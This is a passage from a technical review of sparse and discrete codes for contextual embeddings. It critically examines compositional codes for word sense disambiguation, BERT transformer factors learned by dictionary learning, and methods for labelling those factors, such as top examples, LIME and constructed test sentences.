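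With Gumbel noise, each unit scores highest with exactly its own probability. The noise also pushes the encoder to concentrate its probability on one unit. If the encoder spreads its probability over several units, the decoder receives a different blend each time and reconstructs the vector badly, whereas a unit with a dominant probability almost always scores highest despite the noise. Shu and Nakayama found that a constant temperature of 1 worked well. After training, the encoder simply turns on the highest-scoring unit in each group.

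### Looking up a sense by counting matches

Sobroza and colleagues store the codes of labelled examples in a binary associative memory, a network that completes a stored pattern from part of it. The idea comes from *Sparse neural networks with large learning diversity* (Gripon and Berrou, 2011), which describes a network with units in groups and connections that are either present or absent. To store the word *brain*, with one group for each letter position, the network connects the units for the five letters to one another. If the first letter is missing, the network can recover the *b* because its unit is connected to all four remaining letters. If the network has also stored *train*, *b* and *t* fit equally well. After storing *brain*, *grade* and *gamin*, the network also accepts *grain*, which it never learned, because each connection in *grain* belongs to one of the three stored words.

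Sobroza and colleagues' version has an upper layer of code units and a lower layer with a node for each stored use of a word. Each node connects to the $M$ units that are on in the code for that use. To disambiguate a new use, the program turns on the units of its code and picks the node with the most connections to them.

Suppose the sentence is about officials expecting Basra to fall, and the code for *fall* is (2, 1, 2, 1). With made-up codes for three stored uses, the count is:

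| Stored use | Sense of *fall* | Code | Matching groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | be captured | (2, 1, 3, 1) | 3 |
| B | be captured | (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 |
| C | drop through the air | (1, 1, 2, 3) | 2 |

Use A has the most matches, so the program outputs "be captured". If the new code had been (1, 1, 3, 2), A and C would have tied with two matches each. The paper gives no rule for such ties.

The stored code with the most matches is the one that differs in the fewest groups, so this memory performs a nearest-neighbour search. Each example has its own node, so the memory cannot blend several examples into one that was never stored, as happened with *grain*, but it grows with every example. The search takes little compute because SemCor has only about ten labelled examples per distinct word. However, the memory can only return senses that it has stored. Raganato, Camacho-Collados and Navigli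 (2017), in *Word Sense Disambiguation*, calculated that gaps in SemCor's coverage limit systems that learn from it alone to 91.5 on the pooled test.

### What the compression figures count

An ELMo vector of 1,024 numbers at 32 bits each takes 32,768 bits. Recording which of a group's 64 units is on takes 6 bits, because $2^6 = 64$, so a code with 128 groups needs $128 \times 6 = 768$ bits. That is about 42.7 times smaller, though the paper gives 42.6. The smallest code has 32 groups of 32 units and needs $32 \times 5 = 160$ bits, which is 204.8 times smaller.

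These ratios compare a code with a dense vector for the same labelled example. If the examples came from SemCor, the dense vectors would take up about 926 MB, the largest codes 22 MB and the smallest 4.5 MB. But in the ELMo baseline, Peters and colleagues store only one average vector per sense, which comes to about 137 MB for SemCor's 33,362 senses. The codes are 6 to 30 times smaller than that.

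The encoder also takes up space. Shu and Nakayama gave their hidden layer half as many units as the code. If Sobroza and colleagues did the same, the encoder for the largest code would have about 38 million weights and take up 151 MB, more than the averages it helps to replace. The encoder for the smallest code would need about 4 MB, so that version would still save a lot of space. Both systems must also run ELMo, which has 93.6 million parameters, on every new sentence.

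### The scores and their baselines

Sobroza and colleagues compared four code sizes with two earlier systems, ELMo with averaged sense vectors and context2vec, a 2016 network that also reads the text on both sides of a word:

| Method | Units in the code | Units on | Compression | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| context2vec | – | – | – | 67.9 |
| ELMo | – | – | – | 69.0 |
| 128 groups of 64 | 8,192 | 128 | 42.6 | 73.4 |
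| 64 groups of 64 | 4,096 | 64 | 85.3 | 72.7 |
| 64 groups of 32 | 2,048 | 64 | 102.4 | 72.4 |
| 32 groups of 32 | 1,024 | 32 | 204.8 | 72.5 |

The two baseline figures are probably not directly comparable. Peters and colleagues reported 69.0 for ELMo, but on only four of the five test sets. On all five, Loureiro and Jorge list 67.9 for ELMo and 69.0 for context2vec, the reverse of the table above, and Raganato and colleagues also give 69.0 for context2vec. The codes beat both systems in either case, leading ELMo by 3.4 to 5.5 points depending on the code size and the ELMo figure used.

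This is a large gain for a method that discards information. The autoencoder's only input is ELMo's vector, so it cannot add information about the sense. But it could make the sense easier to find by dropping details that vary between uses of the same sense. Shu and Nakayama saw something similar with static vectors. Their least compressed code raised accuracy on film reviews from 87.2% to 88.2%, and they suggested that compression acts as a strong form of regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting accidental details.

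The gain could also come entirely from keeping a sense's examples separate in memory, and not from the codes, because the average of two very different kinds of use may resemble neither. Searching for the nearest single ELMo vector, without compression, would show how much of the gain comes from this, but Sobroza and colleagues do not report such a search.

The size of the code makes little difference. Cutting it from 768 bits to 160 lowers the score by 0.9 points, and 32 groups of 32 units beat 64 groups of 32 by only about seven words on a test of 7,253. Replacing ELMo with BERT helps about as much as the codes do. Loureiro and Jorge got 73.5 from averaged BERT vectors without compression.

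### A sparse sum without coefficients

These codes look very different from the sparse codes of the earlier sections, but Shu and Nakayama's decoder rebuilds a vector in nearly the same way. It stores one codebook vector for each unit and adds up those whose units are on:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} A_m[k_m]$$

Here $k_m$ is the index of the unit that is on in group $m$, and $A_m[k_m]$ is its codebook vector. If the codebook vectors are the columns of a dictionary $\Phi$, this sum is again $\Phi\alpha$, with exactly $M$ coefficients equal to 1 and the rest 0. Training minimises only the squared error and needs no sparsity penalty, because the groups fix how many units are on. Sobroza and colleagues say they adopted the same architecture, though the caption of their diagram mentions a non-linear function after each linear step. If that includes the last step, their decoder computes a non-linear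 function of the sum.

The fixed number of active units makes the discrete code less flexible than one learned with an L1 penalty, which lets a simple vector use few dictionary vectors and a complicated one use many, each with its own strength. With 32 groups, every vector gets 32 codebook vectors at full strength. Each group must turn on one unit even when none is relevant, so a unit may be on only because the other 31 in its group fitted worse.

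The individual codebook vectors also have no fixed meaning. Adding any vector to every entry of one group and subtracting it from every entry of another leaves all the sums unchanged, because each sum includes exactly one entry from each group. The data therefore determine only the differences between entries in the same group. Ordinary sparse coding limits the length of the dictionary vectors, which prevents a similar ambiguity from rescaling them, but nothing here prevents the shift.

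Sobroza and colleagues describe their codes as overcomplete. Three of the four have more units than the 1,024 dimensions of ELMo's vector, but the smallest has exactly 1,024, so it is not overcomplete. With a purely additive decoder, its reconstructions would not span the whole space. Each of its 32 groups contributes only 31 independent differences, so the reconstructions could vary in at most $32 \times 31 = 992$ directions.

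The later *Codebook Features* (2023) builds discrete codes into the language model itself. It replaces a layer's output with a sparse combination of code vectors, so the rest of the network has to use the code. Sobroza and colleagues' codes are separate from ELMo, which does not use them.

### Are the codes interpretable?

The evidence that these codes are easier to interpret than ELMo's vectors is one figure showing the 32-group codes for three uses of *rock*. One use is about a Colombian rock band, one about quarrying sand and rock for construction, and one about demand for rock, sand and gravel. The codes for the two building-material uses differ from each other in 16 groups, and from the code for the band in 26 and 25 groups.

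The ordering is right, but 16 of 32 groups is a big difference for two uses with the same meaning. In Shu and Nakayama's examples for static vectors, the codes of *dog* and *cat* differ in only 4 of 16 groups. Contextual vectors should vary more, since they also reflect the rest of the sentence, but the figure does not show what the differing or matching groups represent. It shows that distances between codes roughly follow meaning for three examples, which the test scores already imply on a much larger scale. The codes would be interpretable only if a person could tell what an individual unit stands for.

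Faruqui and colleagues found sparse static vectors more interpretable than dense ones. Sobroza and colleagues rely on this finding, arguing that it carries over to contextual codes because discrete activations are "human readable". A person can see that unit 17 is on in group 5, but this is no more informative than seeing that the 17th number of a dense vector is 0.3.

Faruqui and colleagues' evidence came from asking judges to spot the odd word out among a dimension's top-ranked words. This ranking was possible because their codes had coefficients of varying size. A unit that is only on or off gives no ranking, and in a code with 32 units per group, the average unit is on for one word in 32, or about 7,000 of SemCor's labelled words. Faruqui and colleagues also made binary codes by setting every non-zero coefficient to 1. They then clustered words with similar codes and listed the most frequent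 words in a few randomly chosen clusters. One list contained *dress*, *shirt*, *ivory*, *shirts* and *pants*, and another consisted of years from the 1960s and 1970s. Such lists show that words with similar codes are related, but not what a single unit stands for. To find that out, Sobroza and colleagues could have shown judges a sample of the words that turn on a given unit, in their sentences, and asked what the words had in common.

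## Learning one set of transformer factors for all of BERT's layers

Berend and Sobroza and colleagues built their codes to find the right entry in a list of senses. Yun and colleagues instead wanted to see what BERT's vectors contain without deciding beforehand what to look for. This was partly because they were dissatisfied with probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier on one layer's vectors to predict something like parts of speech. They objected that most probing tasks are too easy to show what a model can do, that a probe can only confirm a structure someone already had in mind, and that probes make it hard to locate where in the network a piece of information arises. Learning a dictionary without labels avoids the second problem, and they used the same dictionary for every layer to address the third.

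### What a transformer factor is

Yun and colleagues run text through BERT-base, leave its weights unchanged, and collect the 768-number vector of every word piece after each layer. Write $X^{(l)}$ for all the vectors from layer $l$. The training data are these sets pooled into one:

$$X = X^{(1)} \cup X^{(2)} \cup \dots \cup X^{(12)}$$

They assume that every vector $x$ in the pool, whichever layer it comes from, has the form

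$$x = \Phi\alpha + \varepsilon \qquad \text{with every } \alpha_i \ge 0.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise, which they assume is small relative to $x$. The dictionary $\Phi$ has 768 rows and $m$ columns. It is typically overcomplete, meaning that $m$ is larger than 768. Each column of $\Phi$ is a transformer factor, and its coefficient in a vector's code is its activation level for that vector.

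By this definition, a factor depends on the training procedure as much as on BERT. A different penalty, a different $m$ or different text would produce different columns, which would also be transformer factors. The definition doesn't require that a factor mean anything to a reader or that BERT use it, so each of those claims needs its own evidence.

### From skip connections to one dictionary

The argument for pooling the layers rests on the running-sum picture that skip connections suggest. Taken literally, the vector leaving BERT-base's top layer would be the input vector plus 24 additions:

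$$x^{(12)} = x^{(0)} + f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_{24}$$

A vector from layer 4 would be the same sum cut off after $f_8$. Every term in it would also be in the layer 12 vector, so a direction that describes part of the first vector should also describe part of the second. Yun and colleagues conclude that one dictionary can be used for all the layers. This reasoning isn't specific to language, and they also suggest the method for image networks with skip connections.

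Layer normalisation makes the sum inexact and can also change a contribution's direction. It shifts the vector's numbers and rescales them to a fixed spread, then multiplies each of the 768 positions by its own learned gain and adds a separate learned offset to each. Because the gains differ between positions, a contribution from layer 2 points in a somewhat different direction when it reaches layer 10.

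Even if the sum were exact, the conclusion would need two assumptions that skip connections do not guarantee. The first is that each addition is a combination of a few fixed directions. A layer could instead add a different dense pattern for every word, in which case no sparse code would fit. The second is that later layers preserve earlier contributions. A skip connection carries a contribution upwards by default, but a later step can erase it by adding its negative, or can use the same direction for something else.

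Yun and colleagues introduce the running-sum picture as a hypothesis, write that their experiments verify it, and then call it an observation. Those experiments use the shared dictionary and mainly show that a factor's activations change smoothly from layer to layer and that its strongest examples look coherent. Yun and colleagues did not train a separate dictionary for each layer for comparison.

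A shared dictionary that works for every layer is weak evidence on its own. One could learn a separate dictionary for each of the twelve layers and combine all their columns into one, which would serve every layer at least as well as the separate ones did, even if no two layers had anything in common. A shared dictionary would support the argument if it did well without being much larger than a dictionary for one layer, and judging that requires knowing $m$.

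### Finding the codes

Training alternates between finding the best code for each vector in a small batch, with the dictionary fixed, and improving the dictionary, with the codes fixed. Each problem is convex on its own, meaning that any local minimum is also a global minimum. The joint problem is not convex, so a different starting dictionary may lead to different factors.

For the codes, Yun and colleagues use FISTA, an algorithm that Beck and Teboulle published in 2009. It repeats one operation, the shrinkage step:

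$$\alpha \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \alpha + \eta\,\Phi^{\top}(x - \Phi\alpha) - \eta\lambda\big)$$

The difference $x - \Phi\alpha$ is the part of the vector that the current code does not reconstruct. Multiplying it by $\Phi^{\top}$ measures how well each dictionary vector matches that remainder. The step adds each match, multiplied by the step size $\eta$, to the corresponding coefficient, subtracts $\eta\lambda$ for the penalty, and sets any negative result to zero.

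Take again the dictionary with a horizontal, a vertical and a diagonal vector, and let $x = (1, 1)$, $\lambda = 0.27$ and $\eta = 0.5$. All coefficients start at zero, so the remainder is $x$ itself. It matches the two axes with 1 each and the diagonal with 1.41. Half of each match, less 0.135, gives 0.365 for each axis and 0.572 for the diagonal. This code rebuilds $(0.77, 0.77)$ and leaves a remainder of 0.23 in each direction. The axes now match the remainder with only 0.23, which is less than the penalty of 0.27, so their coefficients start to fall. The diagonal matches it with 0.33 and keeps rising:

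| Shrinkage steps | Horizontal | Vertical | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.572 |
| 2 | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.187 | 0.187 | 0.824 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 1.103 |
| Many | 0 | 0 | 1.144 |

The first step spreads the vector over every dictionary column that matches it, and later steps slowly move weight from the axes to the diagonal. FISTA speeds this up by taking each shrinkage step from a point slightly beyond the current code, in the direction of the last change. In this example, it sets the weights on the axes to zero on the tenth step instead of the twentieth. A real dictionary has many overlapping columns and so requires many such transfers. Yun and colleagues report that 300 steps are usually enough, but they run 1,000 to avoid numerical problems.

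In BERT, the penalty has little effect on the strongest activations. One of the highest coefficients that Yun and colleagues report is 9.5, which the penalty would have lowered by about 3% if that factor were acting alone. The penalty would lower a weak factor's coefficient of 0.3 by 90%.

### Updating the dictionary

After computing codes for a batch of 200 vectors, the program updates the dictionary once. For each factor, it takes the part of each vector that the code doesn't reconstruct, weights it by the factor's coefficient in that vector, and moves the factor in the combined direction. Vectors that don't use a factor don't affect its update.

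Yun and colleagues scale each update to the dictionary with an approximate second-order method, which takes account of the error's curvature, or how quickly its slope changes as the dictionary changes. The exact curvature depends on a table of how often each factor is active together with every other one. Yun and colleagues keep only the table's diagonal, which gives each factor a single number based on the squares of its own coefficients. The method divides the factor's update by this number, so a rarely active factor can change as quickly as one that is always active.

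In the toy example, a full step of this kind would lengthen the diagonal from $(0.71, 0.71)$ to $(0.87, 0.87)$, because the penalty left the reconstruction too short. But no column may be longer than 1, and scaling the diagonal back to that length restores $(0.71, 0.71)$, so training cannot remove the shortfall that the penalty causes. If the vector had been $(1.05, 0.95)$, the same step and rescaling would have turned the diagonal slightly towards the horizontal, to $(0.74, 0.67)$, so that it pointed exactly at the vector. Over many batches, each factor turns towards a compromise among the vectors it helps reconstruct.

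The full run takes 200,000 updates and about two days on one Nvidia 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. Each update takes less than a second, including its 1,000 FISTA steps, and the run processes 40 million vectors in all, counting repeats. Zhang and colleagues had used nearly the same procedure on static vectors on a smaller scale, with batches of 100 and 500 FISTA steps.

### Keeping "the" from dominating

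The main addition to the earlier procedure is a weight for word frequency. A random sample of English text is full of *the*, *of* and commas, which contribute most of the total error. Without a correction, the dictionary would improve fastest at reconstructing their vectors. Zhang and colleagues had sampled words in proportion to their frequency without correcting for it, and suspected that this caused some of the factors they could not interpret.

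Yun and colleagues give errors on frequent words less weight when updating the dictionary, without sampling those words less often, so that every word in the vocabulary contributes equally. The weights don't affect the codes, because the FISTA steps don't use them.

The paper describes the weight inconsistently. The text calls it the "square inverse frequency", while the formula gives $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is the frequency of the word piece. The formula fits the weight's stated purpose because it makes common and rare words contribute equally to the objective. The objective squares the error, so a weight of $1/\sqrt{f}$ on the error becomes $1/f$. If one word is 100 times as common as another, a sample contains 100 times as many of its vectors, but each counts a hundredth as much. With a weight of $1/f^2$ on the error, the common word's total contribution would be a millionth of the rare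 word's. "Square inverse" is probably a slip for "inverse square root".

The formula also puts the weights in the wrong place. It reads $\lVert X - \Phi\Omega A \rVert^2$, where $A$ is the matrix of codes and $\Omega$ is the matrix of weights. $\Omega$ has a row and a column for each word vector in the batch, but a matrix between $\Phi$ and $A$ needs a row and a column for each factor. Multiplying the whole error by the weights, as in $\lVert (X - \Phi A)\,\Omega \rVert^2$, makes the sizes fit and matches the text's description.

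The released code seems to do the same. credwood's *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability* describes adapting the code to other language models, and reports that the code multiplies each vector's error by the inverse of the token's frequency before updating the dictionary. The error is squared in the objective but not in the update rule, so a weight of $1/f$ in the update is equivalent to $1/\sqrt{f}$ in the objective.

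Because all word pieces contribute equally, one that occurs only a handful of times has as much influence over the whole run as *the*, concentrated in a few batches. One unusual occurrence can therefore shift a factor a long way. A milder weight might have made the factors steadier, though Yun and colleagues do not report trying one.

### What the paper leaves out

Anyone repeating the experiment has to start from the preprint, because the version that Yun and colleagues published in a workshop's proceedings in June 2021 refers readers to an appendix for the algorithm but doesn't include it. The preprint's appendix gives the settings above, but neither the appendix nor the main text gives the number of factors.

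The main text discusses factors numbered as high as 322, which only sets a lower limit on the total. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 factors for 300-dimensional vectors. The same ratio would give 2,560 for BERT-base, but Yun and colleagues may have chosen differently. Without the total, a reader can't tell what fraction of the factors the printed examples represent.

Yun and colleagues also do not report the reconstruction error, which would show whether $\varepsilon$ is small relative to $x$, or the average number of active factors per vector, which would show whether the codes are sparse. Both are needed because increasing the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ reduces the number of active factors but increases the error. They tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.03 to 3 and chose 0.27 without explaining why it was best. The low end of that range probably gives accurate reconstructions with many active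 factors, and the high end poor reconstructions with few, but where 0.27 falls between them is unknown.

The objective also has a smaller inconsistency. In the appendix on optimisation, the squared error is multiplied by ½, as in the formula given earlier for sparse coding. The ½ is missing in the appendix that explains how to find which words in a passage raise a factor's activation. Without it, the error counts twice as much relative to the penalty, so the same $\lambda$ of 0.27 would have the effect of 0.135. If the code also differed between the two uses, the activations in the second would be slightly larger and more factors would be active.

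The meaning of "layer 0" is also unclear. The pool is defined as starting at layer 1, but several results are for layer 0. This could be BERT's input vector, which contains no information about neighbouring words, or the output of the first layer, which does. The difference matters for any claim that a factor does not yet distinguish two senses of a word at layer 0, because a factor could hardly distinguish them from input vectors alone.

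The pool may not contain vectors from all twelve layers. credwood reports that the code collects them from every other layer. The single-layer results that Yun and colleagues publish are consistent with this, since they all come from layers 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Skipping layers probably does little harm if neighbouring layers are similar, as the skip-connection argument implies, and it halves the number of vectors to compute and store.

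credwood also noticed that the "sentences" in the code are not sentences. They are passages cut to a certain length, wherever the cut happens to fall. One begins in the middle of a phrase, with "'s prosecutors convicted Wilson", and ends with the heading of the next section of the article. The three passages that credwood prints each have about 50 words. Because a passage can take in parts of several sentences, a factor can in principle respond to patterns that cross sentence boundaries. But if the passages are all about this long, then what Yun and colleagues call long-range dependencies span a short paragraph at most, although BERT can process about ten times as much text at once. The odd beginnings also mean that BERT often has to interpret a word without the start of its sentence, and credwood wondered whether a more careful division of the text would change the factors.

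The source of the text is not stated either. The printed examples write hyphens as "@-@", which matches WikiText, a collection of well-rated Wikipedia articles often used for language modelling. Some of the factors also look like they came from Wikipedia text. One responds to pairs of years in the names of football seasons, and another to measurements followed by a conversion in brackets. Both are common in Wikipedia, and a dictionary learned from novels or conversations would probably have used those columns for other patterns.

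### The risk of pooling raw layers

Yun and colleagues pool the vectors as they come out of BERT, without adjusting for differences between layers. If one layer's vectors are longer than another's, they have more influence on the dictionary. Suppose the vectors have length 10 at one layer and 20 at another, and the codes miss each by a tenth of its length. The errors are then 1 and 2, or 1 and 4 after squaring. The second layer's errors would count four times as much in training, though the codes are equally good for both layers.

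The penalty makes the difference worse because it stays at 0.27 per unit of coefficient however long the vector is. Without the penalty, a pattern that makes up 2% of each vector's length would have a coefficient of 0.2 in the short vector and 0.4 in the long one. With the penalty, these drop to zero and 0.13. The factor would seem to switch on at the second layer, although its share of the vector had not changed. A factor's coefficients may also grow from layer to layer only because the vectors get longer.

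The mean can also shift between layers. If all the vectors at a layer share a component, every code for that layer must represent it, since the formula $x \approx \Phi\alpha$ has no constant term to absorb it. Some factors would then be active for nearly every word at that layer and give no information about the word. Zhang and colleagues had found unclear factors of roughly this type even in static vectors, weakly active on more than a tenth of the vocabulary. When layers are pooled, such a factor could peak at one layer and seem to represent something BERT learns there.

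It is hard to judge how badly this affects BERT, because Yun and colleagues report neither the average length nor the mean of the vectors at each layer. The length problem may be fairly mild. Layer normalisation gives every vector a length of $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$ before applying its learned gains and offsets, so length cannot build up from layer to layer as it does in models that leave the running sum unnormalised. But the offsets add the same vector to every word at a given layer and differ between layers, so the mean almost inevitably shifts from layer to layer.

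Later researchers corrected for such shifts before training. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the pooled layers of GPT-style models. These are small networks that learn a dictionary and compute codes in one pass. They found that average vector length increases with depth in those models, so they standardised the vectors to mean zero and variance one and measured the error as a fraction of the variance. This kept a layer from counting for more only because its values are larger. Their autoencoders also include a learned constant that accounts for any remaining common component.

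Lawson and colleagues also tested a version that loosens the assumption that a direction has the same meaning at every layer. Before pooling, it applies a separate linear map to each layer's vectors, trained beforehand to bring them closer to the final layer's coordinates. The maps address a problem that rescaling does not, since layers whose vectors have equal length can still use the same direction differently.

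Rescaling also has a drawback, because it can make a steady contribution look as if it is fading. Suppose a contribution from layer 2 stays the same size up to layer 10, while the other layers add more and more to the vector. Its coefficient would stay constant in raw vectors, as expected if each layer adds to a running sum, but would fall once the vectors are divided by their growing length. Coefficients reflect a contribution's size in raw vectors and its share of the vector in rescaled ones, so whether a factor seems to fade or grow across the layers depends on which kind of vector the dictionary was trained on.

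## How a factor is given a meaning

Training produces a dictionary of unlabeled factors, and a factor's 768 numbers don't show whether it represents a verb, a topic or nothing in particular. Yun and colleagues name a factor by reading the words that activate it most strongly. For some factors, they also estimate how much each token in a passage contributes to the activation. For one factor, they write new sentences to test whether its activation matches its label.

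### Reading the strongest examples

For a given factor and layer, Yun and colleagues collect the 1,000 word vectors with the largest coefficients, together with the passages they came from, and look for what the examples have in common. They labeled factor 42 "something unfortunate happened" because its top examples at layer 10 include a broken foot, a fire on a ship and a death from fever. They had first tried to interpret the 768 individual numbers in BERT's vectors the same way, but found no clear meanings.

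If the words with the largest coefficients for a factor share a property, the factor probably responds to it. But the examples usually share several properties, and the person writing the label has to choose one.

The preprint's appendix prints fifteen examples per factor, enough to question some of the labels. Factor 99 is labeled "past tense", but in all fifteen of its examples a critic, a publication, a ratings body or a publisher is judging or releasing something, as when Rolling Stone ranked "Imagine" or Columbia Records released a single. A general past-tense factor should also respond to battles and marriages, so the label is almost certainly too broad. The examples for factor 24, "male name", include passages about the mushroom *Mutinus elegans* and the dinosaur *Camarasaurus grandis*, so "part of a long proper name" might be a more accurate label.

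The lists also contain less evidence than their length suggests. The fifteen examples for factor 50, "doing something again, or making something new again", include only ten different passages, five of which appear twice. The repeats may occur because BERT splits a word such as *revamped* into pieces, and two pieces of the same word can both reach the top of the list.

For ten factors, Yun and colleagues also counted how many of the 200 strongest examples fit the label. This is a useful check on the label's accuracy, but it can't detect a label that is too broad. For instance, the label "past tense" would score almost perfectly for factor 99, since nearly all of its examples are in the past tense.

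### Estimating what each token contributes

The coefficient is for one word, but that word's vector depends on the whole passage. To find out which other tokens matter, Yun and colleagues use LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced to explain the decisions of any classifier. LIME changes the input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Here the output is the factor's coefficient for one word at one layer.

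Take a passage of $T$ tokens. The program makes many copies of it and, in each one, replaces some randomly chosen tokens with BERT's symbol for an unknown word. It runs BERT on every copy, computes the sparse code at the original word's position, and records the factor's coefficient $f(s_n)$. It describes copy $n$ by a row $z_n$ of $T$ numbers, with 1 for each token that it kept and 0 for each that it replaced. The unaltered passage is included as a row of ones. The program then finds the weights $w$ that minimise

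$$\sum_{n} \pi_n\,\big(f(s_n) - w\cdot z_n\big)^2 + \sigma\,\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The weight $w_t$ is the estimated contribution of token $t$. The factor $\pi_n$ makes lightly altered copies count for more. It is the cosine similarity between $z_n$ and a row of ones, which equals $\sqrt{k/T}$ for a copy that keeps $k$ tokens. The last term, the ridge penalty, keeps the weights small. The preprint puts $\pi$ where the matrix sizes do not match, so the formula here is the standard one. The program then repeats the procedure, masking only the tokens with the largest weights.

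As a made-up example, suppose the passage is "smart funny film" and a factor's coefficient on *funny* is 6. In one masked copy, the unknown-word symbol replaces *smart*, and the coefficient drops to 2. The three weights should add up to about 6, and those of *funny* and *film* to about 2, which leaves about 4 for *smart*. The data don't determine how *funny* and *film* share the remaining 2, so the ridge penalty splits it evenly, because $1^2 + 1^2$ is smaller than the sum of squares for any other split. If a second copy masks *film* and has a coefficient of 5.5, the weights become about 4 for *smart*, 1.5 for *funny* and 0.5 for *film*.

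The linear model adds up the words' contributions, which is a poor assumption for a factor that responds to a combination of words. Suppose the coefficient is 6 when *smart* and *funny* are both present and 0 otherwise. Fitted to every possible masking of the two words, LIME gives each a weight of about 2.2, so it predicts 4.4 for the pair and 2.2 for either word alone. The weights identify the right words but don't show that the factor responds only when both are present. Several of the labels describe combinations, including "consecutive adjectives" and the label for a factor that responds to repeated text. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that a linear explanation may fail in such cases, and suggested checking how well it fits the altered copies. Yun and colleagues report no such check.

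LIME's results can also vary between runs on the same input because each run draws different random copies, according to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025). Because a passage full of gaps is unlike ordinary text, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, had a language model fill the gaps with fluent words. They then compared the weights with the words people had marked as decisive. Their method scored 0.681 on film-review sentences, where ordinary LIME scored about 0.51 and chance is 0.5. This score measures agreement with people, though, and a classifier may rely on different words.

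Some tokens get negative weights, meaning that masking them raises the factor's coefficient. Yun and colleagues find these weights hard to interpret and suggest that such words behave contrary to the factor's pattern. The weights could also be a side effect of sparse coding, because overlapping factors can account for the same part of a vector, so a token that activates one factor can lower another's coefficient.

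### Writing new sentences for factor 35

If a label is right, it should predict how the factor responds to sentences that nobody used to write it. Yun and colleagues tested this for factor 35, which they labelled "consecutive adjectives". They started from one of its top examples, a description of an album as "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs", and changed the adjectives before *and*. The last two rows are separate sentences. All the coefficients are from layer 8:

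| Version | Adjectives | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Original | exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun | 9.5 |
| Other positive adjectives | delightful, lively, exciting, interesting | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives | unfortunate, heartbroken, annoying, boring | 8.2 |
| Three adjectives removed | thrilling | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives | natural, smooth, rock, electronic | 6.2 |
| Three adjectives masked | thrilling, plus three unknown-word symbols | 5.3 |
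| New sentence praising a book | innovative, beautiful, brilliant | 7.9 |
| Unrelated sentence about balloons | one | 0.0 |

They conclude that the factor responds more strongly the closer a sentence is to the pattern. The results only partly support this. The neutral list lowers the coefficient by 3.3, while removing three adjectives lowers it by only 1.7, although that leaves just "thrilling and sometimes downright silly". The negative adjectives lower it by only 1.3. If the factor simply detected adjectives in a row, the neutral list should barely lower the coefficient and the removal should lower it much more. The factor seems to respond to expressions of judgement, especially favourable ones, and people often express judgement with a list of adjectives.

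The top examples support the same interpretation. Most of those printed for this factor quote reviews of films, albums or shows. One exception is about Madonna, whom critics had called "meticulous, calculated, domineering and artificial", which is also a list of judgements.

The neutral version does not test tone alone, however. Each figure is the coefficient of a single highlighted word, probably the third in the list, since *thrilling* is the only one left after both the removal and the masking. In the neutral version the third word is the noun *rock*, so some of the drop may be due to that word.

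The masked version keeps the same two adjectives as the shortened one, *thrilling* and *silly*, but scores 5.3 instead of 7.8. Replacing a word with the unknown-word symbol therefore has an effect beyond removing the word. LIME uses the same symbol, so its weights may partly measure that added effect.

A list of adjectives outside a review, such as "a small, square, wooden box", or a judgement without a list, such as "the album is a triumph", would have helped separate the possible labels. The new sentence about a book combines a list with praise, so it doesn't help choose between the labels, and the sentence about balloons has neither. Yun and colleagues describe the balloon sentence as containing a quotation mark, which would have tested whether quotation alone activates the factor, but the printed text has none.

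Researchers now automate this kind of test. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), a language model reads a label and writes some sentences that should activate the feature and some that should not. The label passes if the first group has the higher average activation. "Consecutive adjectives" would pass, since the four new sentences with full lists average 7.9, against 0.0 for the balloons. An entirely wrong label would fail this test, but one that leaves out half of the pattern can still pass.

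### When the same direction seems to mean different things

The top examples all come from the text that researchers chose to search. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that changing this text can completely change the apparent meaning. They ran BERT-base on 624,712 sentences from Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For each sentence, they took the final-layer vector of the special symbol that BERT puts at the start, which people often use as a summary of the sentence. They looked at the sentences with the highest values on single neurons, a neuron being one of the vector's 768 positions.

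On the Quora questions, neuron 221 appeared to detect those about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences began with a date and described historical events. In the novels, they were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these collections would have confidently given the neuron a clear label.

To see how general this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people examine each of several sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were top examples or random picks:

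| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Sentences picked at random | 29 | 14% |

The middle row is the most damaging for the method because a direction that nobody trained to mean anything looked as meaningful as a neuron. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

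They give three reasons. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the most extreme sentences in any direction are likely to be near neighbours and therefore to have something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so the most extreme sentences in a direction differ from one collection to another. Finally, people see patterns readily, and some much more than others. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction on average and another found 1.6.

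Some directions had a stable meaning. For 915 common tokens, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a token became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's value rose. This held for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four collections.

These results do not transfer directly to transformer factors. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied whole-sentence vectors, mostly at the last layer, and left single-word vectors for future work. A factor is also more selective than a random direction, because sparse coding gives most factors a coefficient of exactly zero for any one word, while every vector has some value along a random direction. If a factor is active only on a narrow class of words, its top examples are typical of that class and not just the highest values on a continuous scale.

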